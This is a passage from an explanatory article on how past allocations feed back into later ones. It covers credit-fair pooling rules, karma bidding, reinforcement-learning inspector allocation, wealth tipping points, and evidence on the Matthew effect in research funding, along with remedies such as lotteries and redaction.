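| Member | Wanted in rounds 1 to 5 | Received if the first tells the truth | Received if the first asks for nothing in round 1 |
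|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1, 2, 0, 0, 3 | 1, 1, 0, 0, 2 | 0, 1.5, 0, 0, 3 |
| Second | 3, 0, 1, 1, 2 | 2, 0, 1, 1, 1 | 3, 0, 1, 1, 0 |
| Third | 0, 2, 2, 2, 0 | 0, 2, 2, 2, 0 | 0, 1.5, 2, 2, 0 |

In both cases, the three requirements other than strategyproofness determine who gets what. If the first member tells the truth, the third member is the only lender in round 1 and has first claim on the spare unit in round 2. In the last round, the first member has 2 credits and a claim to 3 units, but the second member owes nothing and is entitled to 1. The first member ends up with 4 units.

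If the first member pretends not to need anything in round 1, the second borrows that unit too and goes deeper into debt. The first and third members are now equal lenders, so anonymity requires them to split the spare unit in round 2. By the last round the second member is still in debt and has no claim, and the first gets all 3 units. By lying, the first member gives up one unit in round 1 and gets 1.5 more in later rounds, for a total of 4.5.

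To profit from this lie, the first member must predict what everyone will want four rounds ahead. Under LendRecoup nobody can gain within the current round by lying, so gaming is probably a bigger danger in small groups with regular habits than in large pools with unpredictable demand. An organisation can also give up one of the other properties. For example, if everyone keeps their own unit, the rule is credit fair and strategyproof but wastes whatever members don't use.

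Credit fairness also takes the members' contributions as given. A member who contributes little has a small claim in every round. If contributions depend on earlier awards, repaying lenders exactly preserves the inequality that those awards created.

Other systems use the record to find out who needs the resource most. *A self-contained karma economy for the dynamic allocation of common resources* (Elokda, Bolognani and colleagues, 2022) describes schemes in which people earn points called karma by giving way and spend them by bidding. Someone can save points when their need is mild and bid high when it is urgent. Karma can be earned only by yielding the resource, so rich people have no automatic advantage. In the paper's model, everyone bids strategically, and simulations produce efficient and fair results when people are similar and care enough about the future. The paper's closest real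 example is in the United States, where food banks receive shares and use them to bid for donated food.

People may not bid as well as the model assumes. *Dynamic Resource Allocation with Karma* (2024) reports an experiment in which 90 percent of participants did better than they would have under random allocation, but the lowest tenth did worse. If members of a disadvantaged group are less experienced at bidding, karma could create a new gap between groups.

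### Six inspectors and ten sites

Past allocations can also change how much people need the next one. *Policy Optimization with Advantage Regularization for Long-Term Fairness in Decision Systems* (Yu, Qin and colleagues, 2022) uses an incident-monitoring task from the study that accompanied ML-fairness-gym. An allocator sends six inspectors to five sites each round. Incidents occur at random, and each inspector can catch one. If a site gets no inspectors, its average number of incidents rises by 0.1 in the next round. Otherwise it falls by 0.1 for each inspector.

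The fairness measure covers all the rounds so far. For each site, it divides the number of incidents caught by the number that occurred (plus one, to avoid dividing by zero), then takes the largest difference in this ratio between any two sites.

The greedy policy estimates the incident rate at each site and sends each inspector wherever another catch is most likely. It had been the best and fairest policy in the original study. Yu and colleagues found that it tended to concentrate inspectors on one site while the others got worse, then move them to the next, so the rates kept oscillating. Programs trained by reinforcement learning kept the rates lower and steadier and earned more reward.

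With ten sites, the greedy policy collapsed and incidents rose out of control. This happened because six inspectors at one site lower its rate by 0.6, but the rates at the other nine sites rise by 0.1 each, so the total rises by 0.3. Sending the inspectors to six different sites would lower the total by 0.2. With five sites, concentrating on one still lowers the total, at least until that site's rate reaches zero.

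But even in the ten-site version, the greedy policy was fairer than two of the trained programs, one with no fairness term and one whose reward penalized unfairness. This measure isn't enough on its own, because an allocator can score well by missing a similar fraction of incidents at every site.

Yu and colleagues' own method applies the fairness term to the program's estimate of how much better an action was than its usual choice. The method lowers that estimate if unfairness is above a set tolerance, and lowers it further if unfairness has grown. With ten sites, the program trained this way earned much more reward than the other two and was also fairer. The reward comparison may overstate its advantage, since the score included a penalty for unfairness. An existing method for learning under constraints was about as fair but took two to three times as long to train.

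Yu and colleagues' method did less well in a later test. *Striking a Balance in Fairness for Dynamic Systems Through Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Lear and Zhang, 2024) used a version of the task in which neglected sites can deteriorate at different speeds. It measured short-term fairness by whether sites had received equal attention over a recent period, and long-term fairness by whether their incident rates became equal. Yu and colleagues' method did best on short-term fairness but was among the worst on long-term fairness and reward. In a lending simulation, it kept approval rates for good borrowers similar while the gap in credit scores grew.

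Hu and colleagues' program combines the two goals. It moves an inspector to a less-visited site if it rates the two sites almost equally, and its training rewards smaller differences in incident rates. It achieved the best long-term fairness, with a fairly high reward. Each team's method did best on the kind of fairness it was designed for, and all of these results come from simple simulations. But the two goals do conflict, because equal attention cannot keep two sites equally safe if one deteriorates twice as fast as the other. *Achievement and Fragility of Long-term Equitability* (2022) likewise found in simulations that communities easily lost long-term equality of outcomes once the allocator also gave weight to equal allocations.

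An allocator can check for such problems while the system is running. *Runtime Monitoring of Dynamic Fairness Properties* (2023) presents a monitor that tests whether incidents at two sites have similar chances of discovery.

### When a temporary transfer is enough

Keeping a permanent record may be unnecessary if one large intervention can close the gap for good. Acharya, Arunachaleswaran and colleagues, in *Wealth Dynamics Over Generations*, study when this works. In their model, populations have the same distribution of talent but different average wealth. A college sees a test score that reflects both, and it values both, perhaps because rich students pay full fees. The next generation's average wealth, on a scale from 0 to 1, equals the fraction of the population that the college admitted:

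next wealth = Φ(K × ((1 − α) × current wealth − τ)).

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, α is the weight the college puts on talent, and τ is its admission threshold. K is smaller when the test is a better guide to what the college wants.

Apart from borderline cases, this S-shaped curve has either one fixed point or three. If there is one, every population ends up there, and a transfer only makes the gap close sooner. If there are three, the lowest and highest are stable, and the middle one is a tipping point. In one of Acharya and colleagues' examples (α = 0.1, τ = 0.5 and K of about 5.5), the fixed points are at 0.003, 0.61 and 0.98.

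| Generation | Population starting at 0.50 | Population starting at 0.70 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.39 | 0.76 |
| 2 | 0.21 | 0.85 |
| 3 | 0.04 | 0.93 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 0.97 |
| Long run | 0.003 | 0.98 |

A temporary transfer is enough if it lifts the poorer population past the tipping point. A transfer that falls slightly short can look successful for a while. A population that starts at 0.50 and gets a transfer of 0.10 is still at 0.56 two generations later, but it falls to 0.25 by the fifth generation.

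Spreading the money out can be very wasteful. A population at the lowest fixed point needs a single payment of about 0.61 to pass the tipping point. If a government pays 0.21 per generation instead, this takes 16 generations and costs about 3.4 in total. If it pays 0.19, the population gets stuck at about 0.07 for as long as the payments continue and falls back when they stop. Acharya and colleagues prove that a constant payment is sure to work only if it exceeds the largest amount by which wealth would otherwise fall in one generation, which is about 0.20 here.

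They also prove that one large payment is best unless the government discounts the future heavily. Suppose the government gives money a weight of 0.9 and speed a weight of 0.1. The single payment is then best if costs in the next generation count for at least 90 percent as much as costs today. Small payments are better if the next generation's costs count for less than about 60 percent as much.

Baek and Makhdoumi's hiring model has a similar threshold. But the effect of a single transfer does not last in an urn with an exponent above 1, or where chance keeps reopening gaps, as in Pokharel and colleagues' college. An allocator therefore needs to know which kind of system it faces before spending its whole budget on one transfer.

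Changing the college's rule may remove the need for a transfer. Admitting more people either leaves only one fixed point or raises both stable fixed points and lowers the tipping point. If the college values only talent, it adjusts for any advantage rich applicants have on tests, so there is always a single fixed point.

That correction requires the college to know which population each applicant comes from, just as Srinivasan's simulated bank sees each borrower's group. If the law forbids the college to use this information, or applicants decline to provide it, the college cannot make the correction, and an allocator in the same position can't keep a tally for each group. *A General Incentives-Based Framework for Fairness in Multi-agent Resource Allocation* (Kumar and Yeoh, 2025) shows how an allocator that can record groups can use their accumulated totals to adjust an existing allocation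 program without retraining it, even when the members of each group change. Individual records don't require knowing anyone's group, but they miss anything that happened before a person's record began, so an applicant whose parents were refused starts with the same blank record as one whose parents were admitted.

Like Jabbari and Wang's lending model, Acharya and colleagues' main model sets no limit on capacity. In their simulations, lasting gaps appeared in about 16 percent of the settings they tried when there were places for half of all applicants, compared with 8 percent when there was room for everyone. They did not study how well transfers work when places are limited.

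## How strong the loop is in research funding

Most of the models so far rely on an assumption about how much an award changes the recipient's later chances, but in research funding people have measured this effect. Funders record who applied, how reviewers scored each proposal and who won, so researchers can estimate how much of a winner's later success the award itself causes. They can also study how the award has this effect, since it might impress later reviewers, improve the winner's research or simply keep the winner applying.

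### Applicants on either side of the line

Past grant winners win later grants more often than past losers, but that is weak evidence of feedback because reviewers chose them for their promise. A fairer comparison uses only applicants close to the funding line. If a panel ranks 100 proposals and can pay for 20, the people ranked 20th and 21st are probably about equally good, yet only one gets a grant. If later success changes smoothly with rank except for a jump at the line, the award is the likely cause of the jump. Economists call this method a regression discontinuity design.

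Reviews are noisy enough to make the assumption plausible. *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket* (Wang, 2026) cites an analysis of Australian panel scores in which 59 percent of the 620 winning proposals would sometimes have lost with different reviewers, and only 9 percent of all 2,705 applications would have won every time.

When a panel funds a few proposals below the funding line and rejects a few above it, researchers divide the jump in later success at the line by the jump in the chance of getting the grant. If crossing the line raises the chance of a grant by 80 percentage points and the chance of later success by 8, the estimated effect of the grant is 10 points. This estimate applies only to applicants near the line. The top-ranked applicant might have found money elsewhere, and the comparison doesn't measure how much a grant would help someone near the bottom.

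### The Dutch programme

Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt (2018), in *The Matthew effect in science funding*, studied the main source of grants for young scientists in the Netherlands, which had awarded €2.4 billion to 3,660 people since 2000. Its early-career grant is worth €250,000 and has a strict cut-off, so every winner scores higher than every loser. They compared the two lowest-ranked winners in each competition with the two highest-ranked losers.

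Of the narrow winners, 26 percent later won a mid-career grant, compared with 10 percent of the narrow losers. Excluding the original grant, the narrow winners had received about €40,000 more from four large Dutch and European grants after four years, and €180,000 more after eight. By then they had received more than twice as much as the narrow losers. Their later grants were no bigger, but they won them more often. By 2018, 28 percent of the narrow winners were full professors, compared with 19 percent of the narrow losers.

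Part of the gap arose because only 40 percent of the losers applied for the mid-career grant, compared with 59 percent of the narrow winners. Bol and colleagues found that neither emigration nor leaving academia explained this difference. These figures imply that 25 percent of the losers who applied succeeded, compared with 44 percent of the winners. If the losers had applied as often as the winners, with the same success rate as before, about 15 percent of them would have won, closing 5 of the gap's 16 percentage points. If the winners had instead applied as rarely as the losers, the gap would have shrunk by 8 points. Applying more often therefore explains roughly a third to a half of the winners' advantage.

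Bol and colleagues think the rest may reflect status, because reviewers judge the applicant and can see the earlier award. Applicants just above the funding line did not have clearly more publications or citations than those just below it, so the award doesn't seem to have visibly improved the winners' research. But it may have given them time to write a stronger second proposal, which would not show up in a count of papers.

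### A smaller effect elsewhere

In *The Matthew effect and early-career setbacks in research funding*, Traag, Brady and colleagues (2025) repeated the analysis on 109,624 applications to 14 programmes run by six funders in Europe and Canada. Later-career funding went to 26 percent of people who had won early-career funding and 15 percent of those who had not. Among applicants near the funding line, the figures were 20 and 18 percent. Traag and colleagues estimate that the award itself adds about 3 points, so most of the 11-point difference comes from winners having been stronger candidates. The 3-point estimate is uncertain because the comparison near the line covers only 1,699 people. The reported p of 0.087 means that, in their analysis, there is about a 9 percent chance that the true difference is in the opposite direction.

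The pooled figure hides large differences between funders:

| Funder | Narrow winners who won later funding | Narrow losers who won later funding |
|---|---|---|
| Dutch programme (Bol and colleagues) | 26% | 10% |
| Luxembourg National Research Fund | 46% | 14% |
| Austrian Science Fund | 19% | 15% |
| Canadian Institutes of Health Research | 38% | 50% |
| All six funders in the replication | 20% | 18% |

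For most of the six funders, the difference is small enough that it could be due to chance. Luxembourg is the clear exception, and Traag and colleagues suggest this may be partly because follow-up applications are encouraged there. The Canadian health funder gives bridge grants to some high-ranking applicants it turns down, which may be why the loop is weaker there.

Most of these programmes have no strict cut-off, so the researchers estimated one from the scores and took the five winners and five losers closest to it. To use the remaining applications, they built a statistical model based on each applicant's unobserved quality. In the model, higher quality tends to bring better review scores and more citations, both with a lot of noise, and can also affect how often people apply. Scores determine the chance of funding, with adjustments for field and institution. The model estimates whether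 an earlier award changes how soon someone applies again and what score they get.

For an applicant of average quality, the estimated probability of applying again within five years was 0.36 after an award and 0.29 after a refusal. The probability was about a quarter higher after an award, which would be enough to raise an 18 percent chance of later funding to 22 percent. The estimated effect of an earlier award on review scores was slightly negative, though its sign depended on the assumptions. The effect on applying was positive for every funder that could be analysed separately except one in British Columbia, where it was close to zero.

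This is strong evidence that past winners in these programmes get more funding mainly because they apply more often, but it doesn't rule out favouritism. Many of the funders let a panel discuss the scores before deciding, and if the panel favoured past winners at that stage, it wouldn't show up in the scores.

eLife published three reviews of *The Matthew effect and early-career setbacks in research funding*. One reviewer called the evidence for the Matthew effect "very strong and convincing" but wanted more discussion of what the model leaves out, such as the rise of new fields and funders' shift towards them. Another questioned the assumption that a few researchers are far better than everyone else, and asked why Austria looked different. The third noted that the data follow people only within one funder. An Austrian who is turned down at home and then wins a European grant is counted as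 having given up, so the study may overstate the effect, as Traag and colleagues acknowledge.

If early winners get more funding later because losers stop applying, the advantage should disappear when everyone keeps applying. *Science Utopia?* (2026) reports a simulation of a research community in which language models played the scientists and everyone near the funding cutoff kept applying. Those who narrowly won funding did not later receive detectably more than those who narrowly missed it. But the estimated difference was −1.5 units of funding, with a margin of error of 13 units either way, so the simulation could have missed a real advantage. Language models also may not react to rejection as people do.

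How much an effect of this size would compound depends on whether old awards keep counting. Suppose each award affects only the next competition. If an early award raises the chance of a second by 3 points, and the second raises the chance of a third by the same amount, then the early award raises the chance of the third by 0.03 × 0.03, or about a tenth of a point. With the Dutch figure of 16 points, the increase is 2.6 points. The effect shrinks at each step, unlike in an urn with an exponent above 1. The loop would be stronger if each new panel gave credit for every past award, but neither study measured that.

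### Does early failure make people stronger?

In *Early-career setback and future career impact*, Wang, Jones and Wang (2019) compared 623 junior scientists who narrowly missed a major grant from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) with 561 who narrowly won one, worth $1.3 million on average. A near miss raised the chance of disappearing from the NIH system over the next ten years by 12.6 percentage points. Among those who stayed, 16.1 percent of the near-miss scientists' papers in the first five years were among the 5 percent most cited in their field and year, compared with 13.3 percent of the winners' papers. The two groups published about equally often. The near-miss scientists received $290,000 less from the NIH in the first five years, but the difference disappeared in the next five.

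Wang and colleagues suggest that failure taught people something or made them work harder. The same pattern could appear if weaker losers were more likely to leave. Suppose there are 100 winners and 100 losers, and in each group 50 people write a highly cited paper 20 percent of the time and 50 do so 10 percent of the time. All the winners stay and average 15 percent. If 20 of the weaker losers leave, the remaining 80 average just over 16 percent, although nobody has improved.

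To test this, Wang and colleagues removed winners with few highly cited papers until the same fraction of each group remained, and the losers still outperformed the winners. They also found no difference in earlier records between the winners and losers who stayed. Traag and colleagues object that equalising the fractions may not be enough. Suppose 10 percent of winners leave for reasons unrelated to their work, while the weakest 20 percent of losers leave. Removing another 10 percent of the winners, starting with the weakest, leaves 80 percent of each group, but the remaining winners still include some of their weakest 20 percent, while the remaining losers include none of theirs.

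In the replication, losers near the funding line who reapplied also had more citations than winners who reapplied. But when Traag and colleagues counted everyone near the line, including people who never reapplied, the two groups had similar citations after the first decision. The losers' advantage came mainly from the Austrian funder and didn't appear over ten years. Selection is therefore a good explanation for the replication's results, but it may not explain the NIH results, since the NIH was not one of the six funders. In both cases, the average for people who persisted excludes those whose careers ended.

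### Do past winners use the money better?

The case for concentrating money on past winners would be stronger if grants clearly improved their work, or if reviewers could tell whose projects would succeed. The cleanest test of whether grants improve researchers' work comes from New Zealand, where a health research funder began choosing among shortlisted proposals by lottery in 2013. HERC, a health economics group at Oxford, reports on 88 researchers followed for an average of 3.8 years. Winners published 0.95 times as many papers as losers (plausible range 0.67 to 1.39) and received 1.06 times as many citations. The sample is too small to rule out a substantial benefit.

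Scores predict success only weakly among projects that got funding. Wang's review cites a study of 6,873 grants from the US heart, lung and blood institute. If you compared a project that produced a top-decile paper with one that didn't, the panel would have ranked the more successful project higher about 52 percent of the time. Funders don't see what the rejected projects would have achieved, so this is censored feedback again. When stimulus money allowed the same institute to fund 165 projects that would normally have missed out, their citation impact per dollar was not clearly different from that of 458 projects above the usual cutoff.

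Conference papers avoid part of this problem, since authors can publish a rejected paper elsewhere. Wang used 10,625 papers rejected by a machine-learning conference to test "golden tickets", which let one enthusiastic reviewer save a proposal that the others would reject. Papers with one unusually strong supporter later did about as well as papers drawn at random. Papers with the highest average scores ranked 7.75 percentile points higher in citations than the golden-ticket choices. Reviewers' average scores therefore contain some information even about rejected work, and a funder would lose that information by drawing lots among all its applicants.

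### From individuals to groups

The loop can widen a gap between groups only if one group wins less often early on, gains less from winning or gives up more easily after losing. Suppose 30 percent of one group and 20 percent of another win early grants. If an award adds 3 percentage points to anyone's later chances, this 10-point gap adds only 0.3 points to the gap in later success, or 1.6 points with the Dutch estimate. Larger gaps at later stages must have other causes as well.

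The gaps at the US National Science Foundation (NSF) are much larger than that. Chen, Kahanamoku and colleagues (2022), in *Systemic racial disparities in funding rates at the National Science Foundation*, examined official figures on more than a million proposals from 1996 to 2019. In 2019 the NSF funded 31.3 percent of proposals by white researchers and 22.7 percent of those by Asian researchers. White researchers received 798 more awards that year than they would have at the overall rate of 27.4 percent, and Asian researchers received 432 fewer. In relative terms, white researchers' success rate was 2.8 percent above the overall rate in 1999 and 14.3 percent above it in 2019.

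Chen and colleagues interpret this as cumulative advantage. The widening fits that interpretation, but they used yearly totals and didn't follow individual researchers from one application to the next. The same bias repeated every year, or a change in who applies, could also produce the widening. For example, if white researchers' share of applications fell, the overall success rate would fall, and their success rate relative to it would rise even if the gaps between groups stayed constant. Black researchers' success rate for research proposals also moved closer to the overall rate, from 35 percent below it in 2013 to 10 percent below it in 2019.

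*Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* (Gigerenzer, Allen and colleagues, 2025) reports NIH figures that look more like a persistent gap between Black and white applicants than a widening one. Black applicants for the agency's main grant succeeded 16.1 percent of the time in 2000–2006, compared with 29.3 percent for white applicants. In 2014–2016 the rates were 10.2 and 18.5 percent. Black applicants' success rate was 55 percent of white applicants' in both periods.

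Stavropoulou and Viney (2026), in *Impact of early career medical research funding on subsequent publication outcomes*, studied 814 applicants who reached the final stage of a UK Medical Research Council competition. They weighted the data so that winners and losers matched on age, past income, publications and other known characteristics. Both male and female winners had more research income afterwards than losers of the same sex. Female winners also received more citations than female losers. There was no such difference among men, but based on a rough calculation from the published figures, this contrast between the sexes could be due to chance. The weighting cannot adjust for the panel's judgment of each proposal, so this is weaker evidence than a comparison of applicants who narrowly won with those who narrowly lost.

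Success rates at that final stage were similar, at 46 percent for women and 49 percent for men. If women win about as often and gain at least as much from winning, this loop probably isn't what holds them back. RoRI, the research institute behind the replication, also found no clear gender gap in success rates across 70,000 applications to eight funders, but women were only 36 percent of applicants. It warns that equal rates can hide bias. If women face higher barriers earlier in their careers, those who apply may be better than the men they compete with.

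### Getting refused applicants to try again

If rejected applicants fall behind mainly because they stop applying, the obvious remedy is to encourage the promising ones to reapply. Bol and colleagues suggest telling them how close they came to being funded, which costs almost nothing. Luxembourg's research fund, FNR, now gives merit certificates to proposals that were good enough to fund but didn't fit the budget.

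Randomised trials of such messages are under way. In *Staying in the game*, Cairo (2025) varies what Denmark's Lundbeck Foundation tells rejected applicants and measures how many reapply. *Reapplication for science funding* describes a trial with a planned 1,000 participants, some of whom get tailored information about their proposal. That trial will track later funding as well as reapplications. Cairo's trial runs until the end of 2028, so it may be years before anyone knows how well such messages work.

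Encouraging people to apply doesn't increase the budget, so every extra applicant lowers the odds for the others. Applying also takes time. Gigerenzer and colleagues cite a survey in which lead researchers spent an average of 116 hours on each NSF proposal. One of the eLife reviewers suggested shorter grants to give people more chances. Cutting fellowships from five years to four would let the same budget support a quarter more people, but researchers would have to apply more often.

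### Drawing lots

A lottery among good proposals prevents past awards from influencing the final choice. Winners can still benefit later, although an award may impress future reviewers less if they know it was partly luck. A lottery can also change who applies, which matters more if past awards affect later funding mainly through who applies.

The British Academy's *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases* (2025) describes a scheme for small research grants that began in 2022. Reviewers check each proposal against a quality threshold, and a draw decides among the roughly 60 percent that pass. The number of applicants rose by about 70 percent. The share of applications from researchers of Asian heritage rose from 13 to 19 percent, and their share of awards rose from 11 to 17 percent. Their share of awards was 85 percent of their share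 of applications before the scheme began and 89 percent afterward, so most of their gain in awards came from their larger share of applications.

Thomas, Barnett and Emond (2025), in *Did the switch to using partial randomisation at The British Academy…*, compared the scheme with two British Academy fellowships to check whether that increase was part of a wider trend. They attribute about 500 extra applicants a year to the lottery, with a disproportionate rise among Asian and British Asian researchers. The scheme has since been extended to 2028, partly because three years was too short to judge the research it funded.

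A German foundation for innovation in higher education holds a lottery before peer review. *Lottery before peer review is associated with increased female representation* (Luebber, Krach and colleagues, 2025) reports that 6,033 people submitted a short outline in 2024. The foundation drew 500 of them to write full proposals and funded 152. Women made up 45 percent of applicants and 47 percent of winners, up from 41 and 38 percent in 2022. But the 2022 round was first come, first served, which may have put off people with less free time, so the comparison doesn't show how adding a lottery to an ordinary competition would affect women's share. The researchers also estimate that the 2024 process cost €4.2 million in people's time, and that a conventional competition would have cost €13.1 million. They based the second figure on how likely applicants said they were to submit a full proposal if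 there were no draw first.

### Hiding the record from reviewers

Bol and colleagues also ask whether funders should stop showing reviewers an applicant's past awards. This would help if reviewers favour past winners, as the Dutch results suggest they might. It would do little in the programmes Traag and colleagues studied, where past awards didn't improve scores, and it can't help people who never reapply.

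The best-known trial, *An experimental test of the effects of redacting grant applicant identifiers* (Nakamura, Mann and colleagues, 2021), hid much more than awards. New reviewers scored 1,200 old NIH applications with and without the applicant's name and institution. In matched applications, redaction halved the gap between Black and white applicants' scores, from 0.20 to 0.10 standard deviations, by lowering white applicants' scores while Black applicants' scores stayed the same. The main planned test was not statistically significant (p = 0.17), so the change could be due to chance. If the change was real, white applicants may have lost the benefit of a reputation, or their proposals may have relied more on details that the redaction removed.

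Reviewers of the anonymized applications still correctly named the applicant or research group about a fifth of the time, and staff spent between 4 and 12 hours redacting and checking each application. Giving the applicant's record less weight takes less work. Gigerenzer and colleagues describe a Canadian funder that approved 13.9 percent of men's applications and 9.2 percent of women's when reviewers focused on the scientist, but had no significant gap when they focused on the proposed science. The Australian Research Council gives the proposal 70 percent of the weight and the investigator 30 percent, which keeps some of the information in a track record while limiting how much an earlier win can count.
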